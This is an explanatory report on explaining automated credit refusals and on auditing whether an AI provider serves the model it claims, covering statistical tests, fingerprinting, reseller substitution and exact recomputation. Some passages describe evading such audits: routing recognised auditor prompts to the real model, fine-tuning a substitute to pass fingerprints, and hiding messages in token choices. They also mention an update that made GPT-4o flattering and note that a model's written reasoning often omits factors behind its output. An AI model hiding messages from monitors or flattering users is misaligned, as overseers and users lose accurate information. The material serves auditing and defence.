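The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Scholars disputed for years whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025).

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The assessment company later gave her information suggesting that her credit standing was very good. The Court held that she had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result could be enough, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. Giving her the algorithm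 or a detailed description of every step would not be. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the material to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

The right covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. An earlier ruling extended this to credit scores. Producing a score counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*.

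Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies to high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. It was due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but lawmakers have since postponed the main rules on such systems to December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 86 is outside the postponed chapter but relies on that chapter's definition of high-risk, so it is unclear whether applicants can use it yet.

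In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must send an adverse action notice stating its "principal reasons". Shanklin and colleagues quote the official guidance, which requires these reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender needn't explain how a factor counted against the applicant, and may choose its own method of selecting reasons. In 2025 the consumer finance regulator withdrew its circulars on complex algorithms, but the duty to give reasons remains.

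Both systems require explanations to give the real basis of the decision, but neither sets a test for faithfulness. A counterfactual is closest to what the Court suggested, although the lender must also tell the applicant which personal data it used. Shapley shares suit the short list of reasons in the American format, but a decisive factor can rank too low to be listed, and the guidance forbids leaving out a principal reason. The assistant's written reasoning does not meet either standard by itself, because such reasoning often omits factors that influenced the output.

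The lender can test any of these explanations by running the application again with one fact changed. The assistant's answers vary by chance, so the lender needs to run each version many times. If the assistant refuses 18 times out of 20 with the real card balances and 3 times out of 20 with lower ones, the balances clearly affected its decisions. The test explains the original refusal only if the model, prompt and settings have not changed since.

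## Checking which model a provider is serving

Rerunning a refused loan application is informative only if the same model is still answering. The lender's provider claims that the named model answers every request, but the provider could save money by sending some requests to a cheaper model. To check the claim, an auditor needs a *reference copy*, a trusted copy of the named model that the auditor can run or query. For an open model such as Llama, the auditor can use the published weights. For Claude or GPT, the auditor usually uses the developer's own API.

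Comparing one answer from a provider with one from a trusted copy of the model can't show whether the models match, because random sampling gives different answers even from the same model. Answers can also differ with the randomness switched off. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) put 100 questions to several commercial services with this setting, and no output exactly matched what the same model produced on the researchers' own machines. Small numerical differences between machines can change one token, and with it the rest of the answer.

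The auditor therefore compares distributions. Let P(y | x) be the probability that the reference copy gives answer y to prompt x, and let Q(y | x) be the same probability for the service under audit. The null hypothesis is that they are equal:

H₀: Q(y | x) = P(y | x) for every prompt x that the audit covers

If the data reject this hypothesis, the service's answers differ from the reference copy's. The cause could be another model, a quantised copy, a hidden system prompt or a different sampling setting, and the test alone can't show which.

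### Asking the model, and recognising its style

Asking a model to identify itself is simpler but unreliable. Cai and colleagues asked four models and their quantised versions what they were, 500 times each. The answers gave at most the family and developer, such as Gemma and Google DeepMind, which doesn't distinguish a large model from a small one or a quantised copy. Direct questions about size or precision got a correct answer less than 5% of the time. A provider can also make a model misidentify itself by writing "You are LLaMA, an AI assistant developed by Meta AI" into the system prompt, which usually worked on the three rival models they tried.

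Another approach is to train a classifier to recognise a model's writing style. In earlier research, such classifiers were about 98% accurate at telling different models apart and about 80% accurate at telling larger models from smaller ones in the same series. When Cai and colleagues tested the same kind of classifier on distinguishing four models from their quantised copies, it was about 50% accurate, no better than guessing.

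Some APIs also return the probability the model assigned to each token, which can reveal much smaller changes. But in March 2025 neither Anthropic's API nor Amazon's Bedrock service returned these probabilities. A provider can stop returning them at any time, and the same model gives slightly different values on different hardware.

### The maximum mean discrepancy

With only text to go on, the auditor has to pool many answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, did this with a similarity score k that counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. The *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares the similarity within each side with the similarity between the two sides:

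MMD = E k(y, y′) + E k(z, z′) − 2 E k(y, z)

Here y and y′ are two answers from the reference copy, z and z′ are two from the service, and E is the average over many pairs. If the distributions are the same, the terms cancel and the MMD is zero.

Suppose the prompt is a request for a random number. The claimed model outputs "47" 80% of the time and "42" otherwise, while a cheaper model has these percentages reversed. Two outputs from the same model match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and outputs from different models match 32% of the time. The MMD is 0.68 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.32 = 0.72.

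An MMD estimated from a limited number of answers is rarely exactly zero, so the auditor needs to know how large a value chance alone would produce. In a *permutation test*, the auditor pools the answers from both sides, splits them at random into two new groups and recalculates the MMD, perhaps 1,000 times. If the provider is serving the model it claims to serve, the original grouping is equivalent to another random split. Rejecting the claim only when the original MMD exceeds 95% of the shuffled values therefore keeps the false positive rate at about 5%.

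The test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked models when it used 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each. Gao and colleagues then audited 31 endpoints at nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, at less than $1 per audit. Eleven endpoints deviated from the reference weights. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did, but this does not identify the model Perplexity was serving. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed an optimisation that alters the outputs.

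### When only some requests go to another model

A provider doesn't have to substitute every answer. If it sends a share r of requests to a cheaper model with distribution S, the auditor sees a mixture:

Q = (1 − r)P + rS

The MMD is also a squared distance. Represent each answer as a list of ones and zeros that records which token appears at each position, and let μ be the average list for each distribution. Then MMD = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖². The averages mix in the same proportions as the answers, so:

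μ_P − μ_Q = μ_P − (1 − r)μ_P − rμ_S = r(μ_P − μ_S)

‖μ_P − μ_Q‖² = r² ‖μ_P − μ_S‖²

At r = 0.1, the service in the example answers "47" 74% of the time instead of 80%, and the MMD falls by a factor of 100, from 0.72 to 0.0072. The random error in the estimate shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of answers, so the auditor needs about 100 times as many.

Cai and colleagues measured this by mixing answers from quantised 70-billion-weight Llama models into answers from the originals. When 20% of the answers came from the quantised copy, the test rejected the provider's claim about 5% of the time, the same rate as for an honest provider. With smaller models, it detected the substitution less than 20% of the time even when every answer came from the quantised copy.

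### Answers that give a substitute away

Partial substitution is easier to detect if the cheaper model sometimes gives answers that the claimed model almost never gives. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, call such answers "tells". If a share q of the cheaper model's answers are tells, the chance of seeing at least one in m requests is:

1 − (1 − rq)^m

With r = 0.1 and q = 0.5, 59 requests give a 95% chance. Halving r doubles the number of requests needed, whereas the MMD would need four times as many.

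| Share of requests substituted | Requests needed for the MMD, relative to full substitution | Requests needed with clear tells |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 times | 2 times |
| 20% | 25 times | 5 times |
| 10% | 100 times | 10 times |
| 5% | 400 times | 20 times |

It is difficult to show that the claimed model almost never gives these answers. For the false positive rate to stay below 5% over 59 requests, the claimed model must give such an answer less than about once in 1,200 requests. By the rule of three, the auditor would need about 3,500 reference answers, none of them of this kind, to establish that.

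Zhang, Zhang and Qin's test, IRIS, looks for identifying patterns in the random numbers and strings that models produce. They simulated partial substitution with answers from 17 commercial models. With 30% of requests substituted and 80 requests per audit, IRIS detected the substitution 85% of the time on average. That average excludes 54 of the 272 pairs of models because the test separated them poorly. Many of these pairs were closely related models, which a provider trying to avoid detection would be likely to choose. The experiment also used a more cautious decision rule, under which the number of requests needed grows with 1/r², where r is the fraction of requests substituted.

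Asking for a random number is a good way to probe a language model because models are bad at choosing randomly. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked 165 models for random numbers, colours, cities and other one-word answers in four languages. When asked for a number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max returned 42 in all 30 attempts, while Claude Sonnet 5 returned 47 most often and Llama 3.3 returned 53 most often.

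An auditor can collect these answers from a trusted deployment and measure how much a suspect service's answers differ from them. Bruckner reports the *equal error rate*, the error rate at the threshold where the test wrongly flags honest services at the same rate as it misses substituted models. It was 7.3% with all 40 combinations of question and language, and 10.6% with eight of them, or about 120 requests. These figures are for full substitution. They exclude models that always reason before answering, because their first word is no longer a direct sample.

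*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that combines the answers to five multiple-choice questions into one p-value, so the auditor can set the false positive rate in advance. An audit takes 250 requests and costs between $0.003 and $0.048 for the models priced in the paper. But for some models, even a minor change to the system prompt or sampling settings made the test reject the correct model.

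### Questions at the edge of a model's knowledge

Factual answers depend less on such settings. Questions about common facts don't distinguish models, because most models answer them correctly, and a model's answers about very obscure facts tend to be inconsistent. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses questions between these extremes, which a model answers the same way every time but other models often answer differently. Some of these stable answers are wrong, which doesn't matter because the test only measures whether the suspect service agrees with the reference.

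The auditor asks the official API for questions about obscure numerical facts, asks it each question again under different settings, and keeps the questions whose answers stay the same. The auditor then asks these questions once more to measure how often the API's answers differ from the recorded ones. For Claude Opus 4.6, they differed on 4.3% of 681 questions. After allowing for uncertainty in that rate, the test flags a service if its answers differ from the recorded ones on about 8% or more of the questions.

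Fang and colleagues tested 16 commercial models and caught all 155 full substitutions by a cheaper model or one in the same price class. Their test raised no false alarms in 16 controls without substitution. They then changed the system prompt and temperature and added documents, as businesses do when building products on a model. In 30 trials without substitution, their test raised no false alarms, while the MMD test raised 29 and IRIS raised six. The researchers ran this comparison of their own method against its rivals, but the MMD result is plausible because that test responds to any change in the output distribution.

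The test for partial substitution used replayed stored answers. To reach 95% power, it required 15% to 34% of requests to be substituted when the substitute was a budget model, and 22% to 55% when it was in the same class as the claimed model. A provider that replaced one answer in ten would probably escape detection. The method requires access to the official API. An audit of GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67 once the questions exist.

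### Honest providers with unknown settings

Two honest providers of the same open model can give measurably different answers. IRIS distinguished 14 of 15 pairs of such providers. Bruckner found that 10 of 34 such pairs differed more than the most similar 5% of pairs of different models. Providers choose their own temperature and numerical precision, and may penalise repeated words or add a default system prompt. They rarely document these choices.

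The auditor then has to test a *composite* null hypothesis, which covers many honest possibilities instead of one:

H₀: Q = P_c for some configuration c in a set C of legitimate ones

A test calibrated to a single configuration will wrongly flag honest providers that use another. Allowing for more configurations reduces these errors, but a test that tolerates every configuration may no longer detect anything. Gao and colleagues allowed for two, flagging an endpoint only if it differed from both the full-precision and the 16-bit weights.

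Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, start from the observation that an unusual setting shifts all the answers a little, while partial substitution adds a few very odd ones. They run the claimed model over each answer the service returned and calculate how surprising each token is, s_t = −log(probability of the token). H_t is the surprise the model would expect at that point and σ_t² is its variance. The score for the whole answer is:

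z = Σ(s_t − H_t) / √(Σσ_t²)

Next they find the temperature at which the batch's scores center on zero, which accounts for most of the effect of the provider's settings. Then they count the answers that still score above 3. To set a limit for this count, they simulate honest audits under 16 to 19 configurations, find the count exceeded in only 5% of audits for each configuration, and use the highest. For Qwen's model with ordinary user settings, the limit was five answers in 200.

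With 10% of requests substituted and 200 requests per audit, Mei and colleagues' method had a power of at least 69% in 13 of 16 experiments. On 26 real endpoints that appeared honest, its false positive rate never exceeded 6.9%. When they calibrated the MMD test to the same range of honest configurations and ran it on short answers, it had no power. When the answers were long, their own method almost never detected one substitute, the previous release of the claimed Qwen model as served by its developer.

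The results also depend on what the auditor counts as legitimate. When Mei and colleagues left repetition penalties out of C, the Qwen developer's own service failed 27% of audits on short answers. A provider that openly adds its own system prompt failed 79% of audits on short answers and 99% on long ones. An auditor of the lender's assistant would therefore have to give the reference copy the assistant's system prompt. The method requires the claimed model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on Claude or GPT.

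### Providers that recognise the auditor

All these tests depend on the provider treating the auditor's requests like everyone else's. Cai and colleagues describe how a provider could compare incoming prompts with known benchmark questions, or with questions such as "What model are you?", and send only the matches to the advertised model.

Auditors usually try to avoid detection by making their questions varied and ordinary. Fang and colleagues had a cheap model reword their questions, and the test still worked. Bruckner argues that a provider can't list every way of asking for a random colour, but leaves testing reworded questions to future work. Neither defence helps if the provider recognises the auditor's account or payment details. The method of Mei and colleagues is a better option for a customer using an open model, because it needs only one answer to each ordinary prompt. The lender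 could in principle apply it to answers its customers have already received.

A provider can also make a different model imitate the real one. Zhang, Zhang and Qin cite work in which researchers fine-tuned a weaker model to pass fingerprint tests. Bruckner replies that copying a model's answers to arbitrary everyday questions would be nearly as much work as running it. That may be true for an open-ended set of questions, but answers to a published list of probes are much easier to copy.

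### Unofficial resellers

The clearest signs of substitution come from the unofficial resellers that Zhang and colleagues examined in *Real Money, Fake Models* in March 2026. They started with the published code of papers from two major conferences and found that 21 of the 92 projects that used language model APIs called an unofficial reseller. They then traced the resellers' addresses to other projects and found 17 services in total, along with 116 peer-reviewed papers that had used them. Individuals who did not disclose their identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and four services have since closed.

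In the reseller study, 11 of 24 endpoints failed an identity test that used a fingerprinting tool called LLMmap. One endpoint sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Some of the 11 failures may be false positives, because when Fang and colleagues tried LLMmap on 16 endpoints that were serving the advertised model, it wrongly flagged five. At that rate, seven or eight of 24 such endpoints would fail. The rate may not apply to the reseller study, which used its own trained fingerprint database. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also much less accurate on medical questions through the resellers, which is separate evidence that something was wrong but doesn't identify the cause.

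Fang and colleagues later flagged 7 of 28 endpoints at six resellers, and six of the seven were sold as Claude models. Seven resellers offered Claude Opus 4.6 at both a low and a higher price. The lower-priced version failed at five of them and the higher-priced version at one, as one would expect if the discount came from a cheaper model.

### Paying for reasoning effort

A provider can also run the right model at a lower level of reasoning effort than the customer chose. Many APIs let customers set this level, and higher levels produce more billable tokens. Tests of model identity can't be relied on to detect a reduction, and the provider controls the token counts and response times that might reveal it.

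*Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) presents SWAP, a method for testing whether a service uses the reasoning effort the customer paid for, without a reference copy. SWAP sends the same puzzle to the service twice in random order, once at the paid-for level and once at a lower one, and a program scores both answers. The null hypothesis is that the service secretly treats the two requests alike, in which case each answer is equally likely to be the better one. To be certified, an honest service therefore has to do better on the requests at the paid-for level.

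The auditor keeps score through a series of bets, starting with 1 unit and staking half the current total on the paid answer in each pair. A win multiplies the total by 1.5, a loss multiplies it by 0.5, and a tie leaves it unchanged. If wins and losses are equally likely, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most one in 20, so the auditor can stop and certify the service on reaching 20 with a false certification rate of at most 5%. Eight straight wins would be enough. SWAP spreads its stake over many bet sizes, and its fastest certification took seven pairs of requests.

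The method could certify 20 of the 27 models tested. On a test service built for the purpose, every honest configuration passed, as did 3.7% of the downgraded ones. Six of seven commercial resellers failed to earn a certificate for at least one model. Some had raised the reasoning effort on requests for little or no reasoning, which increases the bill for customers who pay by the token.

Failing to earn a certificate is weaker evidence of cheating than being caught, since an honest service can also fail if more effort barely improves its answers. A reseller that turned "max" effort into "medium" could still earn a certificate if its answers were only compared with a "low" control, so the auditor should compare the paid level with the one just below it.

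### A model that changes under the same name

A developer may also update a model and keep its name. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o markedly more flattering, and OpenAI withdrew it within four days. Because the name hadn't changed, researchers who had tested the model a week earlier couldn't tell whether their findings still applied. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) distinguishes this drift from substitution because drift doesn't require dishonesty. It calls a name stable over a period or group of users if the name always refers to the same configuration there.

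OpenAI's `system_fingerprint` field is a label meant to help developers notice changes in the configuration behind a model name. In 69,600 observations of six model names over two months, no name was stable enough to identify one configuration, not even those with a fixed date. A new label doesn't prove that the model's answers changed, but an audit report that gives only the model's name and date may not identify what the auditor tested.

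The same statistical tests can detect drift if the auditor compares a service with its own earlier answers. Suppose the lender saves answers from its provider and from the developer's official API in January, then repeats the questions to both in June. If both sets of answers have changed in the same way, the developer has probably updated the model. If only the provider's answers have changed, substitution or a new setting is more likely. Because a model update makes saved reference answers out of date, an auditor who compares the provider's June answers with the API's January answers may blame the provider for the developer's update.

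For a closed model, the official API is the only reference copy. If the developer quietly served a quantised version to everyone, its resellers would still pass every test against the official API. Comparing new answers with saved ones might reveal the change, but not if the developer had served the quantised version from the start.

### With the provider's help

A provider can help an auditor verify which model it is serving. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a hidden mark in the reasoning summary that some services show beside an answer. Before deployment, the auditor assigns each model a secret set of words and trains a small add-on that makes its summaries use those words slightly more often. Later, the auditor can check the claimed identity with only the summary and the secret key. Because the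 mark covers only the summary, a provider could use the claimed model for the summary and a cheaper one for the answer. Verifying the answer itself requires more cooperation, such as sharing the random seed so that an auditor can recompute the output, or running the model in a trusted execution environment.

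## Recomputing outputs with a reference copy

An auditor who knows the random seed used to generate an answer can rerun the request on a reference copy and compare the two answers token by token. This test is potentially much stronger than comparing distributions, because the seed should leave only one correct answer. In practice, though, two honest runs of the same request with the same seed often produce different text.

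### Why the same request gives different answers

A language model performs billions of additions for every token. Computers store the model's numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change a sum. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If the machine adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

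A provider's server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the software splits up its sums differently depending on the batch size. The same loan application can therefore produce slightly different numbers at busy and quiet times, even if nobody has changed the model. Changing the number or type of processors has a similar effect, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

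Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, describes an experiment in which a Qwen model with 235 billion weights received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. Random sampling was switched off, so the model always took the most probable token, yet it produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 went on to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

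In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran requests through Llama 3.1 8B one at a time and then again under load. The two answers to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, after which most pairs diverged almost immediately. An auditor who compared only the finished texts would therefore accuse many honest providers.

Engineers can rewrite the software so that it adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With Thinking Machines Lab's version, all 1,000 answers were identical, but a separate speed test took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode for SGLang, an open-source program for running models. Gond and colleagues found that a single request in this mode can slow down the others running with it. When one of 11 requests required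 a repeatable answer, total output fell from 931 to 415 tokens a second. Their system generates text at full speed, rechecks recent tokens in blocks of fixed size and redoes only what doesn't match. More than half of the requests needed no correction.

### Faults in real services

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, publishes the weights of its Kimi K2 models, and many other companies sell access to them. Users complained that the models used tools less reliably through some of these vendors. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* tests this by sending each vendor the same 4,000 requests and comparing the responses with those from Moonshot AI's own service. In November 2025, all tool calls from Moonshot AI's service and several vendors had a valid format, but only about 72% or 73% of those from four other vendors did. If the lender's assistant ran on one of those four, more than a quarter of its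 attempts to look up a credit file might fail.

These figures don't show that any vendor used a cheaper model. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's tests of the genuine weights on vLLM, another open-source program for serving models. At first, only 218 of more than 1,200 expected tool calls worked. The software was leaving out a marker that prompts the model to begin its reply. After the engineer and Moonshot AI fixed this and other formatting faults, 76% of calls were valid. The remaining errors included calls to tools the request hadn't offered, which Moonshot AI's own service blocks with an extra component. The four weak vendors scored much like the plain open-source software, so they may simply have lacked that component.

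Moonshot AI has since released a broader set of tests. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports "widespread" differences between vendors and traces many of the odd scores to wrong sampling settings. Running all the tests in sequence takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each.

A provider can also overlook faults in its own service. Anthropic's routing fault of August 2025 had been running for about three weeks before complaints led the company to investigate, and by then two more faults had appeared. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The other discarded the most probable token. Parts of the sampling code worked at different precision and sometimes identified different tokens as the most probable. A workaround from December 2024 had also been hiding a deeper fault, and Anthropic removed the workaround in August 2025 because it believed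 it had fixed the cause. The deeper fault appeared only with certain batch sizes and could change when engineers switched on debugging tools.

A trusted copy could have exposed the discarded tokens, provided it didn't run the same faulty code. But rerunning a request checks only the step from the model's input to its output. An auditor who reran the model on the inputs it had received would have missed the Claude Code faults of spring 2026 because, according to Anthropic, they didn't affect the software that runs the model. Similarly, an auditor of a Kimi vendor has to format the customer's messages independently, because rerunning the vendor's badly formatted prompt will reproduce the bad answer.

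### Token-DiFR

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, November 2025) presents a method that tolerates rounding differences but leaves a provider little room to cheat. The method, Token-DiFR ("token divergence from reference"), relies on the way common software picks tokens.

At each position, the model gives every token a score called a *logit*. The software adds random noise to each logit and picks the token with the highest total. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, the software picks each token with exactly the probability the model assigned to it. The noise comes from a random number generator, so anyone who knows the seed and the sampling code can reproduce it.

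The auditor needs the prompt, the provider's answer, the seed and the sampling settings. The reference copy reads the prompt and the whole answer in one pass, which yields the logits at every position. Because the copy works from the provider's own earlier tokens, one changed token doesn't spoil the comparison of the rest. The auditor then regenerates the noise and calculates a total for each token i:

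z_i = ℓ_i + T · g_i

Here ℓ_i is the logit, g_i is the noise and T is the temperature, which controls how much the noise matters. The score for that position is the gap between the highest total and the total of the token that the provider returned:

δ = z_best − z_claimed

Suppose there are only three possible tokens and the temperature is 1:

| Token | Logit | Noise | Total | Score δ if the provider returns it |
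|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.0 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| Second | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Third | 0.0 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 2.7 |

The auditor's copy picks the second token. If the provider returned the first, the score is 0.2, which a rounding difference could explain. If it returned the third, the score is 2.7, which rounding would rarely produce. An auditor without the seed would consider the first token most likely, since the model gives it a probability of 57%.

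A single token is weak evidence, so the auditor caps extreme scores to keep a few outliers from dominating, then averages the scores over many tokens. To set the threshold, the auditor runs the claimed model honestly on trusted machines, ideally with several types of processor, and measures how high the average goes. A provider fails if its average exceeds the threshold.

### How well Token-DiFR works

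Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three open models with up to 30 billion weights. In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens exactly matched those from the reference copy. Small faults are hard to spot because a slightly altered model often returns the correct token more than 95% of the time.

The researchers measured detection by calculating how often a batch of tokens from an altered model scored higher than one from the unaltered model. For 4-bit quantisation of the largest model, the result was 0.9993 with 300 tokens. An auditor who must avoid false accusations needs more text. When the researchers counted only thresholds with a false positive rate below 1%, the result was 0.977 with 300 tokens and 1.000 with 1,000.

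Three hundred tokens is roughly one long answer, so an auditor could often catch this kind of substitution from a single answer, whereas distribution tests without a shared seed have to pool many. Subtler changes still require pooling. For example, it took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to reliably detect that the model's working memory of the conversation was stored at 8-bit precision.

The seed also makes the test harder to cheat. A simpler test measures how unlikely the provider's tokens are, on average, under the reference copy. Karvonen and colleagues defeated that test by adjusting a quantised model's temperature until its average matched the original model's, but the same adjustment didn't defeat Token-DiFR.

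The method is weakest when it has to tolerate a wide range of honest behaviour. When the auditor and provider used the same hardware and software, Karvonen and colleagues could reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 on the largest model by averaging the scores. They could not when they accepted several types of processor as honest. One popular program ran this model so differently that its scores resembled those from the 8-bit memory, and the researchers left it out of the honest group. A provider using that program could reasonably object if it failed the check.

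Providers also have to disclose their sampling code and let customers set a seed. The customer should choose the seed because a provider that could pick one afterwards might search for a seed that fits a short answer from another model. Many providers speed up generation by having a small model propose tokens for the large one to accept or reject. Karvonen and colleagues outline a way to check such a system but haven't tested it.

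Sampling at temperature zero adds no noise, so an auditor can run the test without a seed. Karvonen and colleagues tested five companies serving Llama 3.1 8B this way, using 2,000 prompts and about half a million tokens for each. The results for Groq and SiliconFlow were consistent with the precision they advertised. The other three differed more from the reference, but at least two of them were using an older prompt format, which probably explains much of the difference. A dishonest provider could pass this test by running the proper model only for requests at temperature zero.

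### Fingerprints of activations

Comparing tokens gives an auditor little information, because two models can calculate different numbers and still pick the same token. A provider can give the auditor more to compare by recording some of the model's activations while it generates an answer. Storing every activation would take too much space. For Llama 3.1 8B, the activations from the last layer alone take about 262,000 bytes per 32 tokens.

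*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) reduces this to 258 bytes. Once every 32 tokens, the method keeps only the 128 largest values in the last layer's activations, because rounding affects large values less than small ones. It stores the coefficients of a polynomial that passes through these values. The auditor runs the reference copy over the text, recomputes the values and checks whether the differences stay within fixed limits. In Ong and colleagues' experiments, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms. Karvonen and colleagues, however, report that its fixed limits are too loose to catch quantisation.

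Their own version, *Activation-DiFR*, multiplies the list of activations a by a random matrix P that the provider and auditor share, which compresses thousands of numbers into a few:

f = P · a

The auditor does the same with the reference copy's activations and measures the distance between the two short lists. This random compression roughly preserves the distances between activations. Activation-DiFR detected 4-bit quantisation almost perfectly from two tokens and needed 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC.

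Neither method requires a shared seed, but neither shows that the claimed model generated the text. A matching fingerprint shows only that the model produces these activations when it reads the text. The lender's provider could use another model to write a reply that recommends a costlier loan, run the claimed model over that reply, and hand over a matching fingerprint.

A provider could save money by writing answers with a cheap model and using the claimed model only to read them. Karvonen and colleagues are too optimistic in arguing that it couldn't, because it would still have to run the claimed model. By their own account, a model often reads a finished text three to five times faster than it generates one. Checking the tokens against a shared seed as well closes most of this gap, so they recommend using both methods for critical applications.

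The auditor also needs enough computing power to run the model. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) tries to remove this requirement. The provider commits to its activations when it answers, and the customer later asks it to prove selected values, which takes far less work than rerunning the model. For Llama 2, this added about 1% to the provider's running time. Baser and colleagues acknowledge that these checks don't establish where the text came from either.

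### Matching every bit

All the methods so far accept small differences, and a determined provider can hide things within that tolerance. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, is concerned with rival countries that agree to limit AI development and don't trust each other. One side might conceal messages in the choice of tokens, or add unreported work to a batch. Cankaya, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, shows that an auditor can often reproduce the model's calculations exactly, without slowing down the server, if the provider records five things:

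- the type of processor
- the exact weights, in the quantised form actually used
- how the provider divided the model among processors
- the versions of all the software
- the batch size at each step

With these conditions fixed, repeated runs gave bit-for-bit identical results, even on different processors of the same type. The number of other requests in a batch could change the result, but their content never did. An auditor can therefore check one applicant's answer without seeing other customers' conversations, although some servers would also have to record the lengths of the other requests.

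The exception was software that adds partial sums in whatever order they finish. Cankaya found this only in certain code for models quantised to integers, and Kimi K2 Thinking was the only model tested that couldn't be reproduced for this reason.

An auditor doesn't need the same processors either. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary computer and imitates every rounding step of four NVIDIA processors. For one block of a small Qwen model, it matched all 71 million recorded numbers. Cankaya worked mostly on individual blocks but also checked a complete pass through the model. The program doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token and include most leading models. It also covers only the model's calculations, so an auditor still needs the seed and sampling settings to check the choice of tokens.

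Exact reproduction replaces the threshold with a pass-or-fail test. The provider stores a hash of one activation from late in the calculation, and the auditor recomputes it. A single mismatch exposes a false record, so the auditor can check a small random sample. If a provider sent 10% of requests to a cheaper model, 29 checks would give a 95% chance of catching it. If it sent 0.1%, 3,200 checks would give a 96% chance. Cankaya estimates that 3,200 checks a day on a large model would need about three server processors, not counting the extra computation for imitating the rounding, which multiplies that number by at least ten.

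Such a strict check can fail an honest provider's correct answer because of one wrong batch size entry or an overlooked software update. In one of Cankaya's comparisons, switching between two versions of NVIDIA's software changed the model's internal numbers by 1% to 5%. A provider wouldn't need to record batch sizes if its software always added numbers in the same order. The Chinese company DeepSeek says its V4 models do this with little loss of speed, which suggests that the large slowdowns in earlier tests aren't inevitable.

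### Closed models

Token-DiFR, TOPLOC and exact reproduction all require the model's weights. If the lender's assistant runs on an open model, the lender can download the weights and run the checks on its provider. For Claude or GPT, only the developer, or someone it trusts with a copy of the weights, can run these tests. A developer could use them to check other companies that serve its model, but customers would still have to trust what the developer says about its own service.

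Anthropic runs Claude on processors from NVIDIA, Google and Amazon, but Cankaya's program imitates only NVIDIA's. An auditor using Token-DiFR would have to calibrate it with honest runs on all three, which could make small changes harder to detect.

An independent auditor could hold the weights under a confidentiality agreement and compare their hash with the one in the provider's signed manifest. The auditor would then need a sample of real requests, with their answers, system prompts and seeds. A provider that picked the sample itself could include only requests that the right model had answered, so the auditor should choose the sample after the provider has committed to its full set of records. If the lender keeps its own copies of the answers its applicants received, the auditor can check the provider's records against them. The auditor would hold the developer's weights and may also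 see applicants' incomes and debts, so both the developer and the applicants must be able to trust the auditor.

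## Zero-knowledge proofs about a model

A *zero-knowledge proof* would let the lender check its provider's work without anyone outside the provider holding the model's weights. The provider convinces a verifier that a statement about the secret model is true, and the verifier learns nothing else about the model. An auditor, the lender or even an applicant with a home computer could act as the verifier without a reference copy.

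A provider can prove a statement about a single answer, such as "the model with this published fingerprint wrote this reply to this request". This is called a *proof of inference*, because running a trained model is called inference. It helps check the provider's claim that the named model answers every request. A provider can also prove a property of the model, such as "the model with this fingerprint makes at most 20 errors on these 1,000 loan applications", which helps check the claim about error and bias rates.

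### The steps of a proof

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes how these proofs usually work. The provider first publishes a commitment to its weights θ. When a request x arrives, it computes the answer y = f_θ(x) and produces a proof π that it knows weights which match the commitment and give y for x. The verifier runs a short program on the commitment, x, y and π, and accepts or rejects the proof. The provider can commit to x instead of revealing it, so an outsider could check a loan decision without seeing the applicant's income.

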